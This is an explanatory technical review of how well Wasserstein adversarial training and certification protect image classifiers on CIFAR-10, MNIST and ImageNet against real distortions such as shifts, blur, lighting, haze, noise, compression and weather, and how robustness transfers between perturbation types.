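On CIFAR-10, the distortions are far larger than any radius a classifier is known to withstand. The two smallest, the 5-degree rotation and the 3-pixel blur, each move an image a Wasserstein distance of 0.8. That is 160 times the radius of 0.005 at which the best classifier in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* keeps 56.8% accuracy, and about 3,600 times the median radius of 0.000223 that Levine and Feizi certified. The 20% shift, at 3.7, is 740 times the first radius and about 16,600 times the second.

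These ratios could be up to three times too high, because the papers treat colour channels differently. Wu and colleagues, and Levine and Feizi, scale the three channels together to a total mass of 1, so shifting a whole photograph by one pixel gives a distance of about 1. The formula of Hu and colleagues scales each channel to 1 separately and adds the three distances, which would give about 3 for the same shift. Their published distances don't look like such sums, since the 5% shift has a distance of 1.0 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and MNIST has only one channel. If they are sums, 0.8 becomes about 0.27 in the other papers' units, which is still 53 times the radius of 0.005 and about 1,200 times the certified radius.

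The gap is much smaller on MNIST, and it disappears for the mildest distortions. The best classifier of Wu and colleagues keeps 59.7% accuracy at a Wasserstein radius of 0.5. The 3-pixel blur moves an image a distance of only 0.3 and the 5-degree rotation 0.5, but the largest shift moves it 4.2, about eight times that radius. Proven robustness covers smaller distances, and even the mildest blur moves an image about 23 times the median radius that Levine and Feizi certified on MNIST.

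### A worst-case guarantee is only a floor

Wasserstein training did not help even with mild blur on MNIST, which suggests that small radii are not the whole explanation. Under the 3-pixel blur, the Wasserstein-trained classifier labelled 88.0% of digits correctly and the standard one 98.6%. The Wasserstein-trained classifier's lower starting accuracy explains only part of the difference, because the blur lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points and the standard classifier's by 0.3.

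The order is reversed under adversarial attack. The exact attack by Wu and colleagues cut the standard MNIST network's accuracy to 1.4% at a radius of 0.3. The Wasserstein-trained classifier of Hu and colleagues kept 67% accuracy at a radius of about 0.26 and 41% at about 0.51, although it faced a weaker attack.

The two results are compatible because one concerns the worst image in the ball and the other concerns one particular image. Let f be the classifier, y the correct label and T a distortion that keeps every image x inside its Wasserstein ball. Then

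P[f(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball] ≤ P[f(T(x)) = y]

The left side is worst-case accuracy, and the right side is accuracy on the distorted images. Adversarial training aims to raise the left side. The right side can then rise or fall, as long as it stays above the left. For the standard classifier, accuracy on mildly blurred digits is 98.6% and the floor is at most 1.4%. (The blur's cost of 0.3 is an average, so some digits lie outside the ball, but this hardly affects the comparison.)

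A higher floor guarantees an improvement on a distortion only if it exceeds the standard classifier's accuracy on that distortion. For mild blur on MNIST, the floor would have to be above 98.6%. None of the MNIST classifiers that Wong, Hu or Wu and their colleagues trained against Wasserstein attacks is that accurate even on clean digits. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier scores only 35.1% under the 3-pixel blur, so a much lower floor would suffice, but it would have to hold at a radius of 0.8.

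The Wasserstein distance is also a poor predictor of how much a distortion lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 5-degree rotation and the 3-pixel blur both have a Wasserstein distance of 0.8, but the standard classifier scores 91.6% on the rotated photographs and 35.1% on the blurred ones. On MNIST, the 5% shift and the 5-pixel blur both have a distance of 1.0, but the Wasserstein-trained classifier scores 91.2% on the shifted images and 75.1% on the blurred ones. The ℓ2 distance is no better a predictor on CIFAR-10, where it is 38.4 for the nearly harmless rotation and only 14.8 for the damaging blur.

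### Would a larger radius help?

Hu and colleagues blamed the small radius, but their training schedule suggests that a larger one will be hard to reach. They let the radius grow from 0.1 to 10, more than twice the Wasserstein distance of the largest distortion in the test. But the network probably never trained on perturbations close to that size. They followed the recipe of Wong and colleagues, in which the attack on a training image stops as soon as the predicted label changes. This usually happens early, so large movements of mass would seldom appear in training.

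The 5-by-5 window of the original attack is a further obstacle. The farthest destination is a corner of the window, two pixels across and two down, at a distance of 2.83. A plan that sent every bit of mass to a corner would therefore cost 2.83, and with this window any larger radius adds nothing. The window also excludes several of the distortions in the test:

- On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the 10% and 20% shifts move everything by 3.2 and 6.4 pixels, and the window allows two.
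- A rotation by an angle θ moves a pixel at distance r from the centre by 2r·sin(θ/2). Halfway along the image's edge, r is 16, so the pixel moves 1.4 pixels at 5 degrees, 2.8 at 10 degrees and 5.6 at 20 degrees.
- The 3-pixel and 5-pixel blurs fit inside the window, and the 7-pixel blur does not.

Widening the window would probably change little by itself. Wong and colleagues tried several sizes on MNIST. A 3-by-3 window made the attack weaker, leaving the standard network with 2.8% accuracy at a radius of 1.83, but attacks with larger windows were all about equally strong. If short movements are enough to fool the network, the attack need not use long ones, even when the window allows them.

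A ball large enough to contain a small shift also contains images whose correct label has changed. With total mass set to 1, a radius of 1 lets an attacker move a tenth of a digit's brightness by ten pixels. An average MNIST digit is about as bright as 100 fully white pixels, so the attacker can move the equivalent of about ten white pixels. That could be enough to draw a bar across the open top of a 4 and turn it into a 9. A classifier that kept the label 4 would be wrong, and training on the image with its old label would teach the network the same error. Wong and colleagues chose a growing radius because they hoped it would limit the harm from such "impossible" adversarial examples.

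Results with ℓp limits are not encouraging either. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks trained at a range of radii on common corruptions, which are simulated versions of ordinary image damage such as noise, blur and fog. Accuracy on almost all the corruptions fell once the training radius passed 1 or 2 on the paper's scale, and average accuracy was highest at 2 for both network designs tested. Wasserstein training may behave differently.

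### Scattered movements and smooth ones

The perturbations in Wasserstein training also differ in kind from ordinary distortions. The exact attack of Wu and colleagues moves only a few pixels because its budget is small. At a radius of 0.005, the attacker can move about 15 average pixel values, out of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 photograph, by one pixel. The attacker chooses the values that raise the loss most, and these need not be adjacent or move in the same direction.

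An ordinary shift moves all 3,072 values the same distance in the same direction. In a rotation, adjacent pixels move almost alike, with movements that differ by about 0.09 of a pixel at 5 degrees and 0.35 at 20 degrees. A blur spreads every pixel's mass over its neighbours in the same proportions. Hu and colleagues describe all these movements as smooth, and propose restricting the attack to smooth movements in future work.

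Training against exact attacks prepares a network to tolerate small, scattered changes. None of these attacks moves a whole object, so any tolerance to that kind of movement would be a side effect. The object outlines visible in the early Wasserstein perturbations probably came from the heavy entropic regularisation in the original attack.

That regularisation might also explain some of the CIFAR-10 blur result, although the MNIST results do not fit this explanation. It spreads each pixel's mass over its neighbours, as a blur does. When Wong and colleagues made it very strong, it blurred the images so much that the attack could not find any adversarial examples. Hu and colleagues kept a regularised projection, so their training images may have been slightly blurred as well as adversarially perturbed. If so, the network was trained on some blur that did not come from the threat model itself,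 and training with the exact attack should produce a smaller gain. But Wong and colleagues used stronger regularisation on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. If Hu and colleagues did the same, their MNIST classifier should have been trained on at least as much blur, yet it did worse than the standard classifier at every blur width.

The gain could also come from adversarial training in general. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that networks adversarially trained with ordinary ℓp limits were more accurate than standard networks when tested on 15 corruptions, including blur, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class. Hu and colleagues compared their classifier only with a standard one, so their test can't show how much of the blur or rotation gain is due to the Wasserstein distance rather than adversarial training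 in general.

### A penalty that helped with shifts

Lin, Dukler and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Diffusion Tikhonov Regularization*, made a comparison that does separate the two. They did not use an attack in training. They trained a 20-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images and added a penalty to the loss for being sensitive to movements of mass. For a network output f and an image x, the penalty is

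Σ ωij (∂f/∂xi − ∂f/∂xj)² · ½(xi/di + xj/dj)

where the sum runs over pairs of nearby pixels i and j. The term ∂f/∂xi is the rate at which the output changes as pixel i gets brighter. The difference between the two rates is therefore how quickly the output changes as brightness moves from pixel j to pixel i. The last factor gives more weight to bright pixels, since a black pixel has no mass to move. The constants ωij and di depend only on which pixels count as nearby. If the penalty is small, the output hardly changes when a little mass moves between nearby pixels anywhere in the image.

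To test the network, Lin and colleagues took 1,000 test images at random, made a sequence of shifted copies of each, and counted how many times the predicted label changed along the sequence. They compared three networks:

| Training | Label changes, horizontal shifts | Label changes, vertical shifts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Penalty on ordinary pixel changes | 7.9 | 9.4 |
| Penalty on movements of mass | 6.5 | 8.0 |

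The penalty on movements of mass reduced label changes by 35% for horizontal shifts and 20% for vertical ones. It also did better than the ordinary penalty in both directions, so some of the benefit came from measuring change by the movement of mass. It did not reduce accuracy on clean images. In another experiment in the same paper, the error on clean test images was 15.4% with this penalty and 16.3% without any penalty.

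This is better evidence for the Wasserstein idea than the shift results of Hu and colleagues, but the gain may disappear under ordinary training, which often includes shifted copies of the images. Lin and colleagues trained their networks without such copies. The standard classifier of Hu and colleagues, which probably did train on them, lost only 1.2 points under a 20% shift, so a penalty would have had little left to improve. Counting label changes also doesn't measure accuracy, because a network that gave every copy the same wrong label would get a perfect score. Lin and colleagues call their results preliminary.

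### How far the results reach

The direct test covers two datasets of very small images, with one network design and one training recipe for each. Hu and colleagues report a single accuracy for each condition and no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. This matters little for the 34-point gain on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, but could matter for the 6.5-point gain on rotated ones. The test also leaves out scaling, which Wong and colleagues expected the Wasserstein distance to cover.

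There appears to be no published replication on a larger network or larger photographs. Wu and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier but did not train one to resist the attack. Larger images would make the problem harder in at least one respect, because the Wasserstein distance measures movement in pixels. A 5% shift moves a CIFAR-10 photograph by 1.6 pixels and a standard 224-pixel ImageNet photograph by about 11, so the same visible change produces a Wasserstein distance roughly seven times as large. A 5-by-5 window also reaches only two pixels in each direction, which is 6% of the width of a CIFAR-10 photograph but less than 1% of the width of an ImageNet one.

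Hu and colleagues released their trained classifiers with the code, so repeating the original test would take little work. The release also includes an MNIST network certified against ℓ∞ perturbations, which they left out of the comparison on shifts, rotations and blur.

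## Which real distortions are not movements of pixel mass?

Most common distortions are not movements of pixel mass. Lighting changes, haze, zoom, colour casts, obstructions, snow and rain all add light to an image or remove it, which rearranging the existing pixel mass cannot do. Noise and compression are closer to rearrangements, but the distance the mass moves is a poor predictor of the damage they do.

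The Wasserstein threat model assumes that an image keeps its total mass, that mass stays in its colour channel, and that a change is large when mass moves far. A distortion that changes the total mass of the image or of a channel is outside the Wasserstein ball at every radius. A distortion that breaks only the assumption about distance is inside the ball if the radius is large enough.

Hu and colleagues measured Wasserstein distances for shifts, rotations and blur, but not for the distortions discussed here, so the distances below are new calculations from the definition unless a source is named. They use simplified images with a total mass of 1. If a distortion changes the total mass, the calculation first rescales both images to a total of 1, as in the original definition.

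### Dimming and the equal-mass repair

The original definition ignored overall brightness, so a dimmed image was at a distance of 0 from the original. When Hu and colleagues divided the pixel values of MNIST images by 30, they fooled the classifier of Wong and colleagues on 86% of them. This could happen because the attack used in training restored each perturbed image to its original brightness, so the network never trained on dimmed images.

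Dividing by 30 is a severe test because it leaves the whitest pixel at about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is almost black. Hu and colleagues also show a misclassified image dimmed only threefold, but they give no error rate for that level and no result for a standard classifier on dimmed digits. The 86% result disproves the promise as stated, but it does not show that Wasserstein training makes a classifier worse in poor light.

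Their repair defines the ball as

B(x, ε) = {x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ε, ‖x‖₁ = ‖x′‖₁, 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1}

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of all pixel values. The last condition removes images that no file could store, in which mass has piled up on a pixel until it is brighter than white.

The limit on pixel values has a large effect on MNIST, where most of a digit's pixels are already close to white and can take little more mass. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, the exact attack at radius 0.1 left a standard network with 42.6% accuracy when pixels could exceed white, and 63.4% when they could not. Wu and colleagues also required equal mass from the start.

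The repair makes the definition consistent but does not change any classifier. A network that failed on dim digits still fails on them, but those failures no longer count against its claimed robustness. Real changes in light nearly always alter the total pixel mass, as when a cloud covers the sun or the camera uses a shorter exposure. The repaired definition excludes all such changes, including an imperceptible 1% dimming as well as a thirtyfold one.

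Uniform dimming has a simpler remedy, which is to rescale every image to a fixed total mass before labelling it. A dimmed copy and its original then become the same input, apart from rounding. But real lighting is rarely uniform. Suppose a shadow halves the brightness of the right half of a flat grey image. The image loses a quarter of its mass. Rescaling restores the total, but the left half then holds two thirds of it instead of half. To match the original, a sixth of the mass has to move half the image's width, which gives a Wasserstein distance of n/12 for an image n pixels wide, or 2.7 at n = 32.

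Overexposure has the same problem. Brightening the row [1, 1, 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4] by half gives [1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6], because the white pixels cannot get whiter. The darker half of the row gains a larger share of the mass, and the Wasserstein distance between the two rows after rescaling is 0.27.

### Haze and lost contrast

Haze mixes the light from a scene with light scattered by the air, much like blending the picture with white. Blending the row [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0] half and half with white gives [1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5]. The total rises from 3 to 4.5, so the equal-mass definition excludes the hazy row.

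Rescaling would not make the Wasserstein distance for haze small either. The three white pixels held all the mass before haze was added, and they hold two thirds of it after rescaling. The remaining third has to move three pixels to the right on average, so the distance is 1, the same as for sliding the white bar over by one pixel. For a row of n pixels with a white left half, a third of the mass moves n/2 pixels on average, so the distance is n/6. At n = 32 this is 5.3, more than the 3.7 that Hu and colleagues measured for a 20% shift on CIFAR-10.

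That cost depends on how the light and dark areas are arranged. If white and black pixels alternate along the row, the same haze still moves a third of the mass, but only to the next pixel, so the cost is one third. Both rows lose the same contrast, but at n = 32 the cost for the other row is 16 times as large. Nothing in the scene has moved in either case. The transport plan carries brightness from light areas to dark ones only because the definition can represent added light only as moved mass.

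*A generalized model for optimal transport of images* (2015) describes the same difficulty in image blending, where one picture gradually turns into another. The paper reports that local differences in mass cause visible artefacts, because the surplus "has to be deposited elsewhere without any structural correspondence". The model therefore includes a source term that can create or remove brightness in place.

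Haze also changes the transport distance of other distortions. In *A Transportation $L^p$ Distance for Signal Analysis*, Thorpe, Park and colleagues (2016) studied the common trick of adding a constant to a signal before rescaling it, which removes negative values. The transport distance between a signal and its shifted copy then shrinks roughly in proportion to the constant, because the features that moved make up less of the total.

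Sliding the hazy row's white bar one pixel to the right, with haze filling the gap, gives [0.5, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5]. Only a ninth of the mass has to move, by three pixels, so the Wasserstein distance is one third instead of 1. A one-pixel shift has a distance of 1 only when the bright object is on a black background. A fixed radius therefore covers a larger shift in fog than in clear air, although fog makes the object harder to recognise.

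Contrast can also fall without any change in total mass, if light areas darken as much as dark areas brighten. The equal-mass definition allows this, but the distance can be large. In a row of 32 pixels, half white and half black, changing the white half to 0.6 and the black half to 0.4 gives a Wasserstein distance of 6.4, larger than for any distortion Hu and colleagues measured.

### Why enlarging an object creates mass

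Scaling can change an image's total pixel mass, although Wong and colleagues listed it among the changes that the Wasserstein distance would naturally cover. If a white digit grows to 1.2 times its size in each direction and stays white, it covers 1.44 times the area, so its mass rises by 44%. To conserve mass, it would have to fade to 69% of its original brightness.

Researchers in image registration, the task of warping one image so that it lines up with another, have long had to choose between these two behaviours. Mang and Ruthotto (2017), in *A Lagrangian Gauss-Newton-Krylov Solver for Mass- and Intensity-Preserving Diffeomorphic Image Registration*, built a program that offers both. If u is the brightness at each point and v is the velocity of the motion there, the two models are

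pixel values travel unchanged: ∂u/∂t + v·∇u = 0

total mass is conserved: ∂u/∂t + v·∇u + (div v)·u = 0

The two models differ only in the last term. Div v is the rate at which the motion stretches area. It is zero for a shift or a rotation, so the two models agree for those movements, and moving the pixel values also conserves mass, except for anything that crosses the edge of the frame. In a zoom, div v is positive everywhere, so the mass-conserving model darkens the image.

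An ordinary photograph follows the first equation, because a white road sign looks just as white from nearby as from far away. Methods for tracking motion in video usually start from this assumption. *Computing the time-continuous Optimal Mass Transport Problem without Lagrangian techniques* (2010) calls it too restrictive in some cases and replaces it with mass preservation. In *Diffeomorphic density matching by optimal information transport* (2015), a mass-preserving method warps a letter J into a V, with the side effect that pixel values change where the J had to stretch most.

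Mass conservation suits images in which each pixel measures an amount of something. The main example in *Diffeomorphic density registration* (Bauer, Joshi and Modin, 2018) is a CT scan of the lungs during breathing. Compressed tissue is denser and absorbs more X-rays, so its value in the scan changes, but the total amount of tissue stays the same. Mang and Ruthotto give PET motion correction as another example, and say that registration between different patients commonly preserves pixel values rather than mass.

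Even lung scans conserve mass only approximately. Bauer and colleagues multiply brightness by the local change in area or volume, raised to a power α, where α = 1 conserves mass exactly and α near 0 leaves pixel values alone. They find that lung images behave as if α were below 1. For photographs of solid objects, α is close to 0. The Wasserstein threat model uses α = 1 for every image, as do the registration methods based on optimal transport that *Transport-based analysis, modeling, and learning from signal and data distributions* (2016) surveys.

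Rescaling both images to the same total brightness would bring the enlarged digit back into some Wasserstein ball. Each bit of mass then moves outwards by a fifth of its distance from the centre, and no other transport plan has a shorter average distance. For a white disc 20 pixels across, the mass lies 6.7 pixels from the centre on average, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.3 pixels. The change in total brightness is harder to predict for a photograph that fills the frame, because zooming in also pushes the borders out of view. The total rises if the borders were dark and falls if they were bright.

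The same problem affects lens distortion and refraction, which Hu and colleagues suggest as cases where the Wasserstein distance should be more meaningful than an ℓp distance. Both move neighbouring pixels together, as Hu and colleagues say, but they can also change an object's size, and a bright object that shrinks without fading loses mass. A wide-angle lens shrinks objects near the edge of the picture relative to those in the middle, and a water drop on glass can magnify or shrink what lies behind it.

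### Are colour changes excluded or free?

A sunset, a tinted window or a wrong white-balance setting makes one colour channel brighter relative to the others. Mass cannot move between channels under the threat model, so it seems to exclude all such changes, but whether it does depends on a detail of its definition.

The formula of Hu and colleagues scales each channel separately to a total of 1, but their repair keeps only the total mass of the whole image constant. If all three channels of an image average 0.5, multiplying red by 1.4 and blue by 0.6 while leaving green alone does not change that total, because red gains exactly what blue loses. This would turn a flat grey image orange. Scaling cancels both factors, so every channel is at distance 0 from its original, and the new image satisfies every condition in the published formula as long as no red pixel rises above 1.

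Read literally, the repaired definition therefore still has the dimming flaw within each channel. A changed colour balance lies outside the ball at every radius only if each channel must keep its own total. Hu and colleagues probably intended that requirement, since they state in a footnote that mass moves only within channels. In their proof for colour images, Levine and Feizi explicitly assume that the attack leaves the red, green and blue totals each unchanged, and they weight the distance in each channel by that channel's share of the mass.

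The gap probably has little effect on the published attacks. An attack that builds its image from a transport plan cannot change a channel's total if the plan never moves mass between channels. *wasserstein attack*, the code that implements the attacks of Wu and colleagues, stores a separate plan for each channel, so it cannot change these totals. But an attacker who worked from the printed formula could recolour images freely, and no published test appears to show how a Wasserstein-trained classifier would respond.

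Fixing each channel's total would close the gap, but as before, recoloured images would leave the ball, and a classifier that fails on them would still fail. One alternative is the distance of Thorpe and colleagues, which adds the difference in colour values to the transport cost, so that a colour change counts even without movement. Crook, Cucuringu and colleagues (2020), in *A Linear Transportation $L^p$ Distance for Pattern Recognition*, developed a version that is several orders of magnitude faster to compute and needs neither rescaling nor equal mass.

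One common colour fault does move pixel mass. Cheap lenses bend red and blue light by slightly different amounts, which shifts the colour channels relative to one another and leaves coloured fringes around objects near the edge of the frame. Each channel keeps its own mass. If the red channel holds a third of the image's mass and shifts by one pixel, the Wasserstein distance is at most about one third for a bright object on a black background.

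### Noise and compression

Random noise brightens some pixels and darkens others by similar amounts. On a 32-by-32 channel with a mean of 0.5, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically changes the total by about 0.6%. Strictly, even that puts the noisy image outside the equal-mass ball, but a tiny brightness adjustment makes the totals equal again. The remaining transport cost comes from moving mass from the darkened pixels to the brightened ones.

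A simple lower bound applies to any two images x and y with a total mass of 1:

W(x, y) ≥ ½ Σi |xi − yi|

Levine and Feizi used this bound to turn an ordinary ℓ1 certificate into a Wasserstein one. The bound holds because displaced mass must travel at least one pixel. It is exact when, for example, all the mass is on one pixel and half of it moves to an adjacent pixel.

For the noise above, the average change per pixel is 0.1 × √(2/π), or about 0.08, ignoring any clipping at black and white. Once the image is scaled to a total of 1, the summed differences equal this average divided by the mean brightness of 0.5, which gives 0.16. The Wasserstein distance is at least half of that, or 0.08. In general, the bound is about 0.4 times the noise level divided by the mean brightness, so it doubles when the same noise is added to an image half as bright.

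The true Wasserstein distance is higher than 0.08, because a pixel with too much mass doesn't always have a neighbour with too little. One valid transport plan, which evens out the noise along each row and then between rows, gives an upper bound of about 0.4 on a 32-by-32 channel. Even 0.08 is 16 times the radius of 0.005 at which the best-tested CIFAR-10 classifier keeps 57% accuracy.

By this measure, noise is a smaller change than moving a bright object by one pixel, though most viewers would judge it the other way round. A standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, which makes the picture obviously grainy, while a one-pixel shift is nearly invisible. The mismatch grows on larger photographs, where the same visible shift counts as a larger change but the lower bound for noise stays the same.

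Thorpe and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion for signals without a pixel grid. When noise alternates rapidly between high and low, each bit of mass has to travel only about one wavelength, however strong the noise is, so the transport distance shrinks towards zero as the wavelength does. They list this insensitivity to such noise as a weakness of transport distances. On a pixel grid, any mass that moves must travel at least one pixel, so the bound above still grows with the strength of the noise.

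JPEG compression behaves much like noise. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Only one pattern carries the block's average brightness, and at a medium quality setting, rounding changes that average by at most about one step out of 255. So nearly all the mass that compression rearranges stays inside its block, where no two pixels are more than 9.9 pixels apart.

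Suppose compression changes pixels by 5 steps on average in an image with a mean of 128. The lower bound on the transport cost is then 0.02. If all the displaced mass travelled the full diagonal of a block, the cost would be 0.2, ignoring the small changes in block averages. JPEG also stores colour more coarsely than brightness, which can shift the channel totals slightly. With a small correction for those totals, the transport cost of compression is low enough that a moderate radius would cover it.

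### Obstructions, snow and rain

A sticker on a road sign or a branch in front of it replaces part of the picture. This removes pixel mass if the obstruction is darker than what it covers and adds mass if it is brighter. The equal-mass definition therefore excludes the result unless the two happen to match in brightness.

After rescaling, the transport cost of an obstruction depends on its position, and is often lower where the obstruction is more likely to hide the object. If a black square covers 5% of a flat grey image 32 pixels wide, its transport cost is 0.5 in the centre, because the missing mass spreads outwards over the rest of the image, and 1.0 in a corner, because the mass has farther to travel. In most photographs, the object is near the centre.

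Falling snow mostly adds mass, in many small pieces. If white flakes one pixel wide cover 5% of a mid-grey image, they add 5% to its mass. When the flakes are evenly spaced, the extra light in each one has to move only a few pixels, and the transport cost after rescaling is about 0.08. The black square in the centre changes the image's mass by the same proportion, but its transport cost is six times as high. Heavy snow that settles on a sign is closer to an obstruction.

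Real weather combines several of these effects. Rain adds bright streaks, lowers contrast and blurs the scene, and drops on the lens bend light. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) used CURE-TSR, a collection of about 2.2 million real and synthetic images of traffic signs. It covers 12 kinds of difficult conditions, including weather, blur, noise, contrast changes and obstructions, at five levels of severity. They argue that hand-written image transformations cannot convincingly imitate the texture of snow or the streaks of rain, so they use a model that learns such changes from images.

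A Wasserstein ball limits the total transport cost but contains no information about what snow looks like. If the radius is large enough to include a light snowfall after rescaling, nearly all the images in the ball look nothing like snow.

### New viewpoints and backgrounds

When a camera moves around an object, hidden surfaces come into view and others disappear. The amount of light from the new surfaces need not match that of any pixel in the old image. A background change has the same effect over a larger area. In both cases, the total pixel mass will almost never stay exactly the same.

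Even a plain shift can break the equal-mass condition by moving pixels off the edge of a photograph. Moving a flat grey CIFAR-10 image by three pixels and filling the gap with black removes 9% of its mass. Hu and colleagues report distances for shifted photographs using images scaled to a total mass of 1, which hides this loss. Under the definition in their paper, many of those shifted photographs would be outside the Wasserstein ball at any radius. MNIST digits don't have this problem because their border is black.

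If the totals do match, the threat model can compare any two photographs, even unrelated ones. Bauer and colleagues cite a 1965 theorem by Jürgen Moser, which shows that if two smooth images on a surface without edges have equal mass and no completely black areas, some smooth, mass-conserving warp turns one exactly into the other. Ordinary warping, which leaves pixel values unchanged, can almost never match two images chosen at random. Equal mass is therefore no evidence that two images show the same object, and only the radius keeps unrelated images out of the ball.

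Wasserstein distance isn't very useful for background changes either. If a small object sits in front of a backdrop that is white on the left and black on the right, swapping the two sides moves nearly all the mass across half the image. In an image 32 pixels wide, that is a distance of about 16, even though the object hasn't changed or moved. Replacing evenly lit grass with evenly lit sand gives a distance of almost zero if the two backdrops match in brightness and total colour.

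The table sorts the distortions by the assumption they break. "Excluded" means outside the equal-mass ball at every radius, and "costly" means inside it if the radius is large enough. All the costs are calculated for simplified images 32 pixels wide.

| Distortion | Assumption broken | Excluded or costly | Cost after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform dimming | Total mass stays the same | Excluded | 0 |
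| Shadow halving the light on one side | Total mass stays the same | Excluded | 2.7 |
| Haze, half blended with white | Total mass stays the same; distance measures the change | Excluded | 0.3 to 5.3, depending on the pattern |
| Contrast loss at constant brightness | Distance measures the change | Costly | 6.4 for a half-white image |
| Enlarging a white disc 1.2 times | Total mass stays the same | Excluded | 1.3 |
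| Colour cast | Mass stays in its channel | Excluded if each channel's total is fixed; free if only the image's total is | 0 |
| Colour fringes from a lens | None | Costly | Up to 0.3 per pixel of slip in one channel |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | Distance measures the change | Costly, after a tiny brightness correction | 0.08 to 0.4 |
| JPEG compression | Distance measures the change | Costly, after a tiny brightness correction | 0.02 to 0.2 |
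| Black square over 5% of the image | Total mass stays the same | Excluded | 0.5 in the centre, 1.0 in a corner |
| Light snow over 5% of the image | Total mass stays the same | Excluded | About 0.08 |
| Rain | Total mass stays the same; distance measures the change | Usually excluded | Not calculated |
| New viewpoint or background | Total mass stays the same; distance measures the change | Usually excluded | From almost 0 to 16 for a new backdrop |

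## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to another?

Robustness to one kind of perturbation often carries over in part to another, but rarely enough to rely on. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks withstands small Wasserstein attacks about as well as the best network trained on Wasserstein attacks, but it fails almost completely when an attacker warps the image. Across large collections of ImageNet networks, robustness to edited images poorly predicts accuracy on newly collected photographs.

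None of the studies below reports how well a Wasserstein-trained network handles fog, noise, compression or new photographs. Hu and colleagues tested shifts, rotations and blur, but the evidence for other image changes is indirect. It comes from networks trained against ℓp attacks, warps or random distortions, and it applies to Wasserstein-trained networks only if they behave like other adversarially trained ones.

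### Training against warps

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack: ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, changes to the numbers that a JPEG file stores, and elastic deformation. Of these, elastic deformation comes closest to moving pixel mass. They used six or seven sizes of each type, 32 attacks in all, and ran every attack against every network.

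An elastic attack chooses a displacement for every pixel, up to a limit ε along each axis, and smooths these displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together. Each pixel then takes the value at its displaced position. Because the attack moves pixel values smoothly and without changing them, it resembles real rotations and lens distortion more closely than a Wasserstein attack does.

Robustness to these warps transferred poorly. Networks trained on elastic attacks were more accurate against elastic attacks than against the other types. On images 224 pixels wide, training with a limit ε of four pixels or more generally raised accuracy against large elastic attacks and lowered it against everything else.

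*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a second paper from the same group, found that elastic training was much better than no adversarial training even against ℓ∞ attacks, but that heavier elastic training helped less. It scores a network by summing its accuracies at six sizes of an attack and expressing the total as a percentage of the sum of the best accuracies achieved by training on that same attack. A normally trained network scored 7 against ℓ∞ attacks. Networks trained on elastic attacks scored 37, 36 and 31 as ε rose from 2 to 4 to 8, while their scores against elastic attacks rose from 68 to 91. The harm in the first paper is probably also relative to milder elastic training.

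The second paper added attacks that use fog, snow and Gabor noise (patches of wavy stripes), in which the attacker adjusts the settings of a simulation instead of individual pixels. Random fog and snow hardly affected the networks, but optimised snow fooled them with lighter flakes than those in heavy random snowfall. The scores therefore measure performance in worst-case weather, which is much harder for the networks than typical weather.

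The original version of this benchmark averages the scores for ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks. A normally trained network scored 14.0. The best ℓ2-trained network scored 50.7, but its accuracy on clean images was 76.8%, about ten points below the normally trained network's. Training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together took twice the computation and raised the best average only to 50.9.

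ℓ2 training helped substantially against every attack except fog. Fog adds light to an image, but so does snow, and ℓ2 training did help with snow. Whether a distortion conserves pixel mass therefore does not predict whether robustness will carry over to it.

Training against larger perturbations of one kind can also make a network less robust to other kinds. As the limit on ℓ∞ perturbations in training rose from 4 to 32 steps of brightness, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72 to 88, but the average score against the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. The same could happen if researchers trained at larger Wasserstein radii. Tests at a single perturbation size would miss such effects. For example, one ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist small elastic attacks well but failed against large ones.

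### ℓp-trained networks under Wasserstein attack

If ordinary ℓp training already protects against Wasserstein attacks, training on Wasserstein perturbations adds less than it seems to. Wong and colleagues found an early hint of such protection when they attacked a CIFAR-10 network given certified training against ℓ∞ perturbations. At a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, its accuracy fell only from 66% to 61%. Their own Wasserstein-trained network lost about as many points.

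But both results come from the weak original attack. Hu and colleagues' stronger attack later cut the Wasserstein-trained network's accuracy to 20% at a similar budget, so the 61% figure is probably also far too high.

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) instead used the exact attack of Wu and colleagues. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against either ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5 or ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, and trained some of them with an added penalty called variation regularisation. The warp attack in the last column moves pixels to new positions, much as the elastic attack does.

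| Training | Clean images | Attack used in training | Wasserstein, radius 0.007 | Wasserstein, radius 0.01 | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 45.8% | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| ℓ2 with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 48.3% | 47.6% | 34.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 82.8% | 47.5% | 26.0% | 16.6% | 4.4% |
| ℓ∞ with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 29.5% | 20.9% | 18.6% |

In the last three columns, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands both the named attack and the one it trained on. Accuracy under the Wasserstein attack alone would be at least as high.

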